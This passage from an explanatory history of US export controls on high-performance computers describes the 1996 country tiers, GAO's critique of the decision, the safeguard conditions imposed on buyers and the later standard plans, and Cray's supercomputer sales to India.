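|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and Turkey | Any speed | No licence needed | 2,862 |
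| 2 | 106, including most of Latin America, South Korea, Singapore, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve | 885 |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia | Up to 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, up to 7,000 for civilian ones | Case by case for military and weapons-related buyers, generally approve for civilian ones | 220 |
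| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost nothing (below 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria) | Generally refuse | 0 |

A manufacturer could ship a workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS to Germany, Brazil or a civilian company in India (an example the bureau used) without applying for a licence. It would need a licence to sell the same machine to an Indian missile laboratory, and officials would almost certainly refuse a sale to Syria. At 8,000 MTOPS, a sale to the Indian company would also need a licence, which officials would generally grant.

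The 1994 rule required an individual licence to export any computer above 260 MTOPS to China. The new limit for civilian buyers there was 7,000 MTOPS, nearly 27 times as high. But between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the need for a licence now depended on whether the buyer was civilian, and the exporter had to decide that. Some exporters got it wrong, and the consequences led Congress to intervene in 1997.

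Other conditions applied even where no licence was necessary. The government could block the sale of a computer of any speed to a buyer involved in weapons proliferation. For every computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, exporters had to record the buyer, any intermediaries, the intended use, the speed and the value. The general licence for these machines barred nationals of Tier 4 countries from physically accessing them or running programs on them, even in a Tier 1 country. For certain commercial buyers, the ban covered only the ability to program the machine. Officials could also demand safeguards as a condition of an individual licence, and GAO noted that these might apply above 10,000 MTOPS in Tier 3 and above 20,000 in Tier 2.

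According to GAO, officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programmes or other activities of concern, membership of nonproliferation and export control agreements, the effectiveness of national export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions, and the country's record in earlier licensing cases. Most of these criteria concern a government's conduct and its relations with Washington, and none shows what its scientists could do with a computer of a particular speed.

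Sorting by country also produced some awkward boundaries. Hong Kong was in Tier 2 and China in Tier 3, and Hong Kong passed to Chinese rule in 1997. Hong Kong bought 82 HPCs in fiscal years 1996 and 1997, while mainland China bought 77. GAO's auditors presented the two together to show what might happen if Hong Kong's separate export controls weakened. The State Department objected because American law treated Hong Kong as a separate territory for trade. The bureau's published lists also mistakenly put Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

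The number of licences approved by the Commerce Department fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997. Applications fell from 459 to 125, while refusals rose from one to six. None of the 77 machines that went to China or the 19 that went to India between January 1996 and September 1997 needed an individual licence.

### GAO's criticism

Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi, who chaired a subcommittee on proliferation, asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 decision. In September 1998 GAO reported two main weaknesses in the Stanford study. It found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers below certain speeds were uncontrollable, and the study had not assessed whether countries of concern could use HPCs for military work, although the government had asked for this.

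GAO objected that the researchers had called the cost of tracking computers intolerable without estimating it. Their criteria for controllability were also loose, ranging from 200 to several thousand units. GAO wanted actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs and a comparison with alternatives such as different licensing procedures.

GAO also found three Japanese companies that competed worldwide and a few European ones that sold mainly in Europe. Japan and Germany controlled exports in much the same way as the United States. The best confirmed machines from China, India and Russia reached about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a new Galaxy computer of 13,000 MTOPS, but American officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

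This evidence answers only part of the Stanford argument. Goodman and colleagues worried mainly about American machines that were sold through dealers, resold second-hand or given more processors after delivery, and a shortage of foreign manufacturers does little to prevent that. However, when GAO asked government agencies for cases of a country of concern secretly upgrading an American computer beyond its permitted speed, they provided none. Few inspections took place, so such cases may have existed, but the researchers' account of leakage remained largely theoretical.

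The second weakness was more serious, because without an estimate of the danger, officials could not judge how much inconvenience the controls were worth. Before the 1996 change, scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how high-performance computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but the Commerce Department told GAO that nobody had used it in the decision.

The Energy Department completed a formal study in June 1998 at the request of a House committee. It concluded that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so extensively. India and Pakistan, which had tested underground that May, might now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rule, civilian buyers in both countries could get any computer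 in that range without a licence, and military buyers could get those rated up to 2,000 MTOPS.

GAO could not find out why officials had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the threshold for military and weapons-related buyers in Tier 3. The figure made little sense by the Stanford reasoning, which held that control was already impossible at more than twice that speed. Harold Johnson, the GAO official in charge of the work, testified at a Senate hearing that officials had told his staff an interagency group chose 2,000 "to be conservative" and that there were no minutes of its meetings (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999).

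Cochran asked whether pressure from the computer industry explained the figure. Johnson doubted it, because he would have expected the industry to push for a higher one. A low threshold for weapons-related buyers is useful even when similar machines are easy to obtain, because it makes a knowing sale illegal and obliges the seller to ask who the customer is.

### The replies

The Stanford researchers told GAO that they could not assess foreign military uses because the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data. They had said so in their study and recommended that someone collect it. At the hearing, Johnson accepted this explanation and agreed that only the government could have supplied the data.

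The researchers also maintained that they had enough evidence to call machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable, although they had no figures for how many were installed at each speed. They were less sure of their definition and, according to Jeffrey Phillips, one of the auditors, admitted that they had not fully met its terms. Cochran pointed out that the definition included the willingness of government and industry to pay for controls, so a computer could become uncontrollable just because nobody wanted to pay for them. Johnson agreed that it could be read that way. This is a real problem, but any judgement about what is practical has it, and the researchers had been open about it.

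The Commerce Department defended the decision more broadly, calling the old policy "a relic of the Cold War." It said foreign availability, or whether other countries sold comparable goods, was a concept from the same period. Officials said the key factor was the huge number of computers already in use worldwide. They added that many military applications ran satisfactorily on machines too common to control, and that a country needed much more than fast computers to improve its weapons industry.

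GAO asked the Commerce Department for the research behind these statements and received nothing beyond the Stanford study. GAO also quoted the department's March 1998 report to Congress, which said that the key to effective controls was setting them above the level of foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which broadly agreed with GAO, objected that this was only the Commerce Department's view. The agency thought that foreign availability was hard to measure and that the United States helped create it by selling computers and parts.

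The Defense Department disputed GAO's finding that the executive branch had made no threat analysis. It said it had considered security risks, had used the Stanford study as only one of many sources, and had based its policy for each group of countries on the numerous military applications it had identified. GAO replied that those applications were American and did not show what China or Pakistan could do.

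At the hearing, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan read the department's letter aloud and pressed Johnson on each sentence. Johnson accepted that officials had considered some risks in designing the tiers, but he would not call this an assessment, remarking that a person may consider something for 30 seconds and move on. Phillips listed the other sources that agencies had shown the auditors: a technical study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an intelligence ranking of countries by their general proliferation activity, and Defense Department work that overlapped heavily with the Stanford study. None of them examined how a particular country might use an HPC. The National Security Council had refused to meet the auditors, so they could not rule out that other material existed.

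Johnson said at the hearing that his GAO staff had not tried to determine the right thresholds and lacked the means to judge whether the 1996 change had harmed national security. He thought that computers below 2,000 MTOPS were probably widely available, although GAO had no data on this.

In April 1998 the Stanford researchers published a follow-up study, which found that computers were still improving quickly and that the executive branch still provided little information on which countries could use HPCs for which military purposes. They also supported reviewing each computer at its maximum potential speed. GAO had not evaluated the study's evidence, but it took a strong interest in this proposal because it implied that better procedures could make some "uncontrollable" machines controllable again.

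GAO recommended that the government consider such a rule, along with physically modifying computers for Tier 3 countries so that customers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. It also asked the Defense Department to assess how countries of concern used HPCs, and at what speeds. The department replied that it had done this in 1995, but it was already carrying out a similar study for the House committee. That study was still unfinished on 1 September 1998, partly because information the department had requested from the Commerce Department arrived only after 1 July.

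## What a safeguard plan required of the buyer

The Bureau of Export Administration listed 36 conditions in section 776.10(h) of its January 1996 rule that it could attach to an individual licence for a high-performance computer. After the agencies had reviewed an application, the bureau told the exporter which of them it required. The buyer signed a safeguard plan accepting those conditions, the buyer's government certified the plan, and the exporter submitted it. Buyers who received a computer under a general licence, including many civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 1996, did not have to sign a plan.

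A plan with all 36 conditions would have come close to putting the computer centre under joint management. The buyer's security staff ran the safeguards day to day. Representatives of the exporter, often the manufacturer, guided that staff and did the most sensitive tasks themselves. Officials in Washington decided on any change to the approved users or uses.

### Custody of the computer

During shipment, the exporter had to protect the computer against theft and could not use the services or facilities of any Tier 4 country. After delivery, the buyer had to keep it in one secure building, guarded at all times. The buyer could not send it abroad or pass it to another organisation in the same country without the bureau's written permission.

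Only the exporter could maintain the machine. Its representatives kept a minimum of spare parts on site, in an area only they could enter, and accounted for all of them. The exporter could not send the buyer any technology for developing or producing the computer. These conditions made it harder for the buyer to add processors from the spare parts or copy the design. They also kept the buyer dependent on the exporter, which gave officials some leverage if the buyer broke the terms.

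The plan also required the buyer to use the computer only for the activities approved on the licence. The exporter could ship only software that supported those activities, but this restriction had limited effect because a competent buyer could write its own programs.

### Who could use the computer

Nationals of the seven Tier 4 countries could not have physical or computational access to the computer without the bureau's written permission. Staff could not give them passwords, knowingly connect the computer to a network those nationals operated, or run work on their behalf. The last rule barred an approved user from running a job for an Iranian colleague and handing over the results. For everyone else, the security staff decided whether each person was acceptable under the licence.

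The exporter's representatives installed the password system, and only they knew how to alter it. The security staff changed individual passwords often and at unpredictable intervals. They could refuse a password to anyone, and they had to refuse one to people whose work did not conform to the licence. They also let as few people as possible near the machine, the operator consoles and the sensitive storage areas.

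The buyer could not link the computer to others outside the computer centre without permission, and officials generally did not allow terminals outside the facility. An approved terminal had to be as well guarded as the centre itself, use only a small share of the processor time and memory, and connect over a dedicated line. Security staff checked each user's identity before granting access. Data from outside went first to a separate processor, where staff could examine it before it reached the main machine. Terminals elsewhere in the same compound were exempt from this step.

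These must have been among the most inconvenient conditions on the list for a university, where researchers expected to log in from their own departments.

### Development mode and production mode

Condition 14 required the operating system to label every job as development or production, because an approved user could still run a forbidden program.

Scientists wrote programs in development mode. Once staff had verified that the application matched the agreed use, a scientist could create, edit, compile, debug and test programs. Security staff could inspect any program at this stage, stop it while it was running and examine its output. They could also limit how much of the computer a scientist used, but only with an exporter's representative present.

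When the program was ready, the security staff and the exporter's representatives examined it together and certified that it conformed to the approved uses. Only then could it run in production mode, with the machine's full resources. In that mode the scientist could not modify any program or use any tool capable of modifying one. Software and physical security measures protected the certified version from tampering. She needed approval to change even one line of it.

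Users could therefore alter a program only in development mode, which gave them a limited share of the machine. Anyone planning a large secret calculation had to get it past the certifiers to use the whole machine, or run it in small pieces in development mode.

These safeguards depended on the operating system. Anyone who could rewrite it could mislabel jobs or falsify the logs, so condition 15 allowed only the exporter's representatives to access its source code, the human-readable text of the program.

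The operating system also recorded how each production job ran, so that staff could build a statistical profile of the program. The rule did not specify which characteristics to record. Natural choices would have been processor time, memory access and the number of input and output operations, which the rule listed elsewhere as things to limit on remote terminals. A forecast that runs every night should have much the same profile each time. If a job with the same name suddenly takes twice as long and reads a tenth of the data, staff have good reason to find out what actually ran.

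The licence could also limit monthly processor time. Users needed the bureau's written approval to exceed the limit, and they had to describe the purpose of every request for access. Suppose a weather bureau has a computer with 16 processors, which gives 11,520 processor-hours in a 30-day month. If its forecasts need 5,000 hours and the licence allows 5,500, a hidden project can use at most 500 hours, about 4 per cent of the machine's capacity, unless the bureau cuts back its forecasts. But the estimate of 5,000 hours comes from the buyer, and a buyer planning to cheat would overstate it to get a higher limit.

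### Logs, audits and inspections

The security staff generated and checked usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. The usage logs had to show at least who had used the computer, when, and for how much system time. A log of access authorisations named the users and projects and gave each project's purpose, and another log recorded security incidents. Every month the security staff and the exporter's representatives reported on how people were using the machine and how the safeguards were working.

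The bureau estimated that each log would take five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. This paperwork estimate did not include the guards, the resident engineers and the auditor, who would surely have cost far more.

The exporter had to post representatives at the site or have them readily available. These representatives had to be present when staff opened accounts, assigned passwords, sampled data at random, generated the daily logs and certified programs. The government could also require the exporter to supply people to help manage and operate the computer for a set period.

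Officials could also insist on a remote electronic connection, either alongside resident staff or in place of them. The company could use it to maintain the machine, inspect work in progress and audit everything that ran, collecting job profiles and logs without visiting. Honest buyers had reason to dislike the connection, because a foreign company that answered to a foreign government could use it to read their unpublished research or commercial data.

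Condition 30 set up a management structure for the centre:

- A steering committee, made up of nationals of the importing country, oversaw management and operation.
- The security staff, chosen by the buyer or its government, carried out an audit every year.
- A technical consultative committee brought together experts from the importing country and the exporting company, including at least one of the exporter's employees. It approved every account and kept the list of users.

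A university or other buyer with many kinds of users also needed a peer review group, with experts from every department allowed to use the computer. The group reviewed each request, set limits for each project, compared the results with those limits and reported any runs that exceeded them. Its members understood the science far better than a security guard would, but they were judging their own colleagues.

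Every quarter an independent consultant audited the computer's use and the safeguards. Both governments had to approve the consultant, and the buyer paid the fee. At least once a year, the buyer also had to accept a physical inspection at short notice by American officials or the exporting company. Inspectors could analyse programs, check current and archived logs, and verify that every user was acceptable. They could read source code, machine code, and input and output data, but only in files that were on the system that day or that staff had previously sampled and stored.

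Staff had to keep logs for one year, and inspectors were supposed to come at least once a year. If an inspection came 14 months after the previous one, the buyer could lawfully have discarded the logs from the first two months.

Buyers who suspected a violation had to tell the exporter and their own export control authorities immediately. The exporter then had to tell the Bureau of Export Administration. The plan's conditions did not require buyers to report directly to the US government.

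### What the buyer's government signed

The 1996 rule supplied the wording for the foreign government's certificate. The government certified that the buyer had declared it would use the computer only for the stated purposes, and that the buyer would establish and follow the safeguards. It also agreed to inform the United States of any evidence of circumstances, such as a change of ownership, that could affect the safeguards.

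The certificate committed the government to little. The government confirmed that the buyer had declared how it would use the computer, but not that the declaration was true. It did not promise to inspect the site, punish the buyer or admit American officials, although Washington could ask for further assurances case by case. The certificate's main value was probably political, because American officials who later found a violation could take it up with a government that had put its name to the arrangement.

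By 2001 the requirement for a government certificate was less strict. *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations repeated the 36 conditions almost word for word, including a mistaken cross-reference in condition 31, but stated only that the certificate "may be required". It also described the arrangement with Japan as providing "uniform and effective safeguards", so at least on paper a buyer could not avoid American terms by ordering a Japanese machine.

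### A new program at a weather bureau

Suppose that a national weather bureau in a Tier 3 country has bought an American computer for forecasting and weather research, under a plan with all the relevant conditions. One of its meteorologists wants to run a new program that simulates the growth of thunderstorms. Her request goes through these steps:

1. She describes the purpose of the work and the processor time she needs. If her request would take the weather bureau over its monthly limit, Washington has to approve it. If she wanted to model river pollution, which is outside the approved uses, Washington would have to approve that too.
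2. The technical consultative committee approves her account. Security staff check that she is an acceptable user and assign her a password, with the exporter's representative present.
3. Staff verify that the application fits the approved use. She then writes and tests the program in development mode, on a limited share of the machine.
4. The security staff and the exporter's representatives examine the finished program and certify it.
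5. The program runs in production mode. She cannot change it, and the operating system records each run.
6. Staff check the logs the next day and include her project in the monthly report. The consultant sees the records at the quarterly audit, and American inspectors may read the program itself at the yearly visit.

The rule gave the staff no test for telling a weapons code from a storm model, and both commonly work cell by cell on a mesh. Their scales and materials are very different, however. A storm model follows air and water over kilometres and minutes, while an implosion model follows metals over centimetres and millionths of a second. A physicist who read a weapons code with its input data would probably recognize it.

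The written request would catch only careless applicants, because applicants word it themselves. The account check would stop an Iranian national and perhaps a scientist known to work at a weapons laboratory, but not a meteorologist whose government had asked her to submit the job.

Development mode left a gap in the safeguards because small calculations could run before anyone certified the program. Staff could inspect the program or its output at this stage but did not have to. A country designing a simple first bomb could do useful work within the limits, while one refining advanced warheads would be more likely to need production mode.

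Certification offered the best chance of detecting a weapons code, because people had to examine a program before it could use the full machine, though they might not have recognised one. The buyer or its government chose the security staff, and the exporter's representatives were likely to be computer experts. The rule did not require either group to include anyone who had seen a weapons code, and few people outside the weapons laboratories had.

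The certifiers also approved only the program, not the data users later fed into it. They could approve a general fluid-flow program for simulating storms, and a user could then run it with the properties of a compressed metal. Staff might notice this when they sampled data at random or examined data arriving from outside the compound, but only the random sampling covered data typed at a terminal inside.

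Job profiles would expose a switch from one program to another. They would be much less useful against a code that had been a weapons code from its first run, because its profile would look consistent. The monthly limit would restrict how much of this work anyone could do, but it would not detect the work. American inspectors could read the program and its data, and could presumably bring weapons specialists along. But the meteorologist might have deleted the input files by then, and unless the staff had happened to sample them, the inspectors would have only a log entry for a project on thunderstorms.

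The plan would therefore have worked reasonably well against a researcher or small group acting without the weather bureau's knowledge. It was much weaker against deception by the government itself, which could choose the security staff and fill the steering committee. Only the exporter's representatives, the consultant and the inspectors would then have been left to prevent it.

### Punishing a breach

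Under condition 28, a violation might be grounds for the Bureau of Export Administration, which issued the licence, to suspend or end it, block spare parts that had not yet shipped, and refuse licences for more. Security staff at the site could withdraw a user's password. The buyer's government had promised only to pass on evidence. None of the 36 conditions set a fine or obliged the buyer to return the computer.

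Suspending a licence took little away from a buyer who already had the machine, so the main penalty was losing spare parts and service. That loss could be severe for the owner of a large vector supercomputer, which only its manufacturer knew how to repair, but was much less serious for the owner of a machine built from mass-produced chips. A later rise in the threshold could also free the buyer from all the conditions.

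The exporter had to report any suspected violation at once, but the penalty gave it a reason not to, since it could lose the business of servicing the computer and perhaps a customer's next order. The consultant and the government inspectors had less to lose by reporting one, although the buyer paid the consultant.

### The standard plan of the 2000s

In later years, most buyers signed a much lighter plan. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, written when the Tier 3 limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about 90 per cent of licences for Tier 3 countries carried a standard plan. The regulations at the time still contained the full list of 36 conditions, and officials could draw on it.

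The bureau published a model for buyers to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* is for an imaginary company in Atlantis that wants a 16-processor server for underwater weather forecasting. The server rates 0.80 WT, just above the 0.75 WT licensing limit of 2006. The sample plan differs from the full 1996 list in nearly every important respect:

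| Subject | Full list of 1996 | Standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's staff | On site or readily available, and present for key tasks | No regular role at the site |
| New programs | Certification before production runs | Inspection "as necessary" and removal if outside the licence |
| Separate development and production modes | Yes | No |
| Monthly processor time | Limit in the licence | No limit in the licence |
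| Usage logs | Daily checks, one year's storage | Checks as needed, two years' storage |
| Independent audit | Every quarter | None |
| Physical inspection | At least once a year, at short notice | At short notice, with no set frequency |
| Remote use | Generally no terminals outside the facility | No remote computational access without approval |
| Nationals of embargoed countries | No access, and no work on their behalf | No access |
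| Signatures | Buyer and buyer's government | Usually the buyer alone |

The meteorologist with the thunderstorm program would face fewer checks under the standard plan. Security staff would still approve her account and supervise the password, but she could write her program and run it at full power the same afternoon. Nobody would have to examine the program first, even if it were a weapons code. The main chance of catching such a code would come later, when someone read the logs or an inspector visited, and under this plan an inspector might never visit. The two-year storage period was an improvement for any inspector who did.

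The standard plan was clearer than the 1996 list about what the buyer must not do. It limited the computer to approved activities and prohibited work on nuclear explosives, on facilities for making chemical or biological weapons, and on complete rockets (including space launch vehicles) or unmanned aircraft capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction. It also barred unauthorised national security work, and work on nuclear fuel facilities or heavy water plants in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

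#### Computational access

The list of conditions in the 1996 rule used the term "computational access" without defining it. The standard plan defined it as the ability to create, load or run a program, including any powers to administer the system. Retrieving stored data did not count, nor did exchanging transactions with an approved program, as a bank clerk does.

The definition let offices abroad use a system's ordinary services without becoming remote users who needed approval. It also let a scientist read the results of a simulation without legally having access to the computer. The 1996 list had partly closed that gap by forbidding work on behalf of Tier 4 nationals, but the standard plan dropped that clause.

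The paperwork for remote users with computational access depended on what they could run. If they had full access and were not limited to particular software, the bureau might want an addendum for each remote site, normally signed by someone there. If they belonged to a large company and could run only certain business applications, one plan was enough, signed by the system administrator or an official of the parent company.

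#### Upgrades and clusters

The standard plan barred the buyer from any "aggregation or upgrade" that would raise the computer's rating without permission. An exporter adding to an existing system had to state the combined rating on the licence application. In the bureau's example, a customer who had 69,000 MTOPS and was buying 140,000 more was treated as buying a 209,000 MTOPS system, which exceeded the licensing limit even though neither part did on its own.

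The ban on upgrades stopped customers who kept their word from buying a machine with spare processor slots and filling them later. It was less effective against clusters. The rating formula still ignored ordinary networks, so a buyer could apparently connect any number of ordinary servers to the licensed machine without breaching the ban. The 1996 condition on networks would have barred links to computers outside the centre, whatever their effect on the rating, but it did not mention links inside the building.

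#### When officials wanted more

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* explains that the bureau accepted the buyer's own signature from most commercial buyers. The agencies could add conditions when the type of buyer or the power of the computer raised the risk. Military buyers and universities in Tier 3, and anyone buying a particularly fast machine, would most likely need a certificate from their government.

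In those cases the exporter could help find the right ministry and brief its officials, but could not handle the signed plan. The buyer took it to the ministry, which certified it and gave it to an official at the American embassy. The embassy then forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington. The guidance does not explain this rule, but it prevented the company with the most to gain from the sale from altering or forging the certificate. Every licensed sale to China also needed a separate end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry, which issued them only to companies that were Chinese legal entities.

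### Banks, insurers and booking systems

Buyers whose computers did routine commercial work got the lightest terms. The 1996 rule listed financial services, insurance, reservation systems, point-of-sale systems, mailing lists for marketing, and stock control for shops and wholesalers. A computer "solely dedicated" to one or more of these uses would usually qualify for a reduced set of conditions. An insurer that let a university run simulations on its machine at night would not have met that test.

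The rule specified only one of the reduced conditions. Commercial buyers had to prevent Tier 4 nationals from programming the computer but could let them use it, as under the general licence. A Syrian employee of a Saudi bank could therefore enter payments, provided she could not write or load a program. This was sensible, since a payments terminal is of no use for designing a warhead. It also spared banks and airlines from sorting their staff and customers by nationality, a heavy burden that would have added very little security.

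The standard plan kept the concession. In 2008 it still defined a commercial user by reference to the regulations' list of safeguard conditions, which the bureau had deleted two years earlier.

### The requirement since 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the 36 conditions from the regulations in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which also replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops. The bureau's stated reason was that a sample plan was available on its website. It moved the basic requirement to Supplement No. 2 to Part 748, which deals with licence applications. After that, the conditions depended on guidance and on what officials decided in each case. Exporters also now had to include a signed plan with the application, whereas in 1996 the bureau had asked for a plan after reviewing the application.

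As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still requires anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries and components for upgrading computers already there. The wording has hardly changed in 20 years, except that Libya and Sudan are no longer among the named countries.

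The applicant must also describe the intended use in detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for the application form do not allow vague descriptions such as "research" or "scientific uses". After a shipment to a Tier 3 country, the eCFR's *§ 743.2 High performance computers* requires the exporter to send the bureau the end user's name and address and the computer's serial number and rating by the end of the following month.

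## Safeguards in practice in India, Israel and China

American officials negotiated safeguards one sale at a time for a decade before the Bureau of Export Administration listed its 36 conditions in 1996. Governments kept most of the terms secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from newspapers, from Cray Research, which wanted to make the sales, and from the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against them.

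### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon, and in 1985 President Reagan had promised to sell the country advanced technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that a supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower machines needed more than 150 hours, over half the forecast period.

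Officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would obtain the technology, or that India would use the computer for military work. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning. India objected that these demands infringed its sovereignty, and the talks were deadlocked for a year. In December 1986 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement. Its terms were secret, but observers generally believed that the United States had given up both demands. India had some bargaining power, since it had also shown interest in a Japanese model.

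Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in a letter (National Security Archive, 1987) that the December agreements were a satisfactory basis for the sale. The two governments still had to agree on a model. India asked for Cray's two-processor XMP-24, but Washington thought it too sophisticated to release and offered the single-processor XMP-14.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the United States and India signed agreements in October 1987, days before Gandhi visited Washington. One covered the sale of a Cray XMP-14 for $20 million, and another set guidelines for future computer exports to India. Cray had previously sold the XMP-14 only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

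In a letter to Reagan that month, also at the National Security Archive, Gandhi hoped that the model would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". His government was more positive at home. In *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, a minister stated that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same technology and identical processors as the model the United States had refused to sell. If the minister was right about the processors, the refusal limited India's computing power but did not deny it access to any design.

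The Indian government signed the contract with Cray and a maintenance agreement on 5 May 1988, according to the Rajya Sabha (1988). The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi.

Indian accounts describe close American supervision. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, wrote that the United States kept the machine under its own direct security until 1994. Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a set of slides for Indian industrialists, listed a ban on nuclear uses and on-site surveillance by American government officials. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of December 1986. Washington may have reversed some of its concessions before the final agreement, or it may have given up operating the computer but kept the right to watch it.

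The Americans may have left because of the February 1994 rule, which freed buyers from their conditions once a general licence covered their machines. By then the XMP-14 was old and fairly slow.

The best evidence that the safeguards worked is that the Indian press complained about them. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that the weather centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian press called this "American highhandedness". *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), in the *Washington Post*, reported that Cray officials cited the coverage as proof that buyers could not divert the company's machines.

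The story reached American readers second-hand, through a company with a commercial interest, but the Indian newspaper had no obvious reason to make the safeguards look effective. It shows the centre enforcing the rule against people who stated their purpose openly. It does not show whether an engineer could have gained access quietly through a friend on the forecasting staff.

It was also odd to keep work on the combat aircraft off the computer, because Reagan's letter to Gandhi offered American technology for the same project, after what he called an exhaustive Defense Department review. The centre was enforcing the list of approved uses, which covered weather and excluded aircraft, regardless of Washington's view of the project.

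### The sale that collapsed

Around 1990 Cray built another X-MP, serial number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, priced at $10 million. The Bush administration then spent two years arguing over how to ensure that nobody used it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. According to a trade newsletter's account of the talks, reposted by Halan (1993) in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, Washington wanted Cray representatives stationed at the institute, and the Indian government refused. Arms control specialists inside the administration prolonged the dispute, and India withdrew in December 1992.

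By March 1993 the computer was on Cray's factory floor in Wisconsin, where the company used it to test replacement parts. The design was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

In *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors* (1998), Ahmed and Mazumdar blamed the failure on a ceiling of 900 MTOPS that the United States had supposedly imposed in 1991. This later explanation is less convincing, because the supercomputer threshold that year was 195 MTOPS and the reports from 1993 all describe an argument about safeguards.

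India accepted supervision at the forecasting centre in Delhi but refused it at the research institute in Bangalore. One likely reason is that an American supervisor at the institute could have seen the unpublished work of every department that used the machine, rather than just forecasts. India also had an alternative by 1992 that it had lacked in 1987.

Both sides of the American debate said the outcome supported their position. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project argued that India's having to build its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. The refusal kept one particular machine from the institute, but the institute soon got another. *Made in America*, a critical opinion article published in The Washington Post in 1998, cited American officials as saying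 that Digital Equipment Corporation shipped the institute a supercomputer in 1996. The article described the institute as a key site for missile research.

### India's own supercomputers

The Indian government gave its Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) about $10 million, the price of the Bangalore Cray, to develop a supercomputer. C-DAC introduced the Param in October 1991. It connected as many as 256 small, readily available processors, which each had their own memory and exchanged data by passing messages. A Param cost about $350,000.

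Other Indian institutions built parallel machines. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre had Anupam, the National Aerospace Laboratories had Flosolver, and the defence research organisation had PACE. By 1996 about a dozen organisations were assembling their own computers.

#### How good the machines were

Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. That ratio seems to rest on a peak speed of 6 billion operations per second, the figure in the trade newsletter. Goodman and colleagues gave the same model, the Param 8600, a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion, which would cut the advantage to about seven times. Both ratios compare peak speeds, which overstate the performance of a machine made of many small processors with separate memories.

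Indian engineers tried the weather centre's forecasting programs on Param, Flosolver and Anupam. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the Param version, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, answered that the program was written for a Cray and that Param had still met the benchmarks. He produced a test result in which the running time fell sharply. Neither man was neutral, since Bhasin had by then left C-DAC for the company that sold Crays and Bhatkar was defending his own product.

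In 1996 the Bhabha centre was planning to buy a Cray, even though it had built its own parallel computer, Anupam. The head of its computer division said it needed a Cray for high-speed jobs because its own machines would have to be modified. The weather centre was reportedly planning to buy a newer Cray as well. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (Down To Earth, 1994) describes an earlier government request for a Flosolver as a standby for the weather centre's Cray. The Flosolver's designer put its price at 5 million rupees, against 200 million for the Cray, and claimed equal computing power.

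Indian supercomputers had not taken over the home market by 1998, although Auerbach wrote in 1993 that they were doing so. Ahmed and Mazumdar counted over 500 installations in India of high-end systems from Silicon Graphics, IBM and Digital, and described the three American firms as dominating the market. C-DAC had sold 30 Params by October 1996. The American total includes workstations, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very wide.

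India sold few supercomputers abroad. Auerbach's list of 14 Param buyers in 1993 included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes, while Martin and Raghuram reported only four foreign sales by 1996. American reports had suggested that India might sell to Iran, Iraq or Libya. In April 1995 India added parallel supercomputers to its own list of goods that needed an export licence.

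#### Whether denial caused them

Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray in Washington, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. The dates support only part of her claim, because C-DAC introduced the Param while India was still waiting for the Bangalore Cray, 14 months before that deal collapsed. The collapse therefore cannot have led to the Param.

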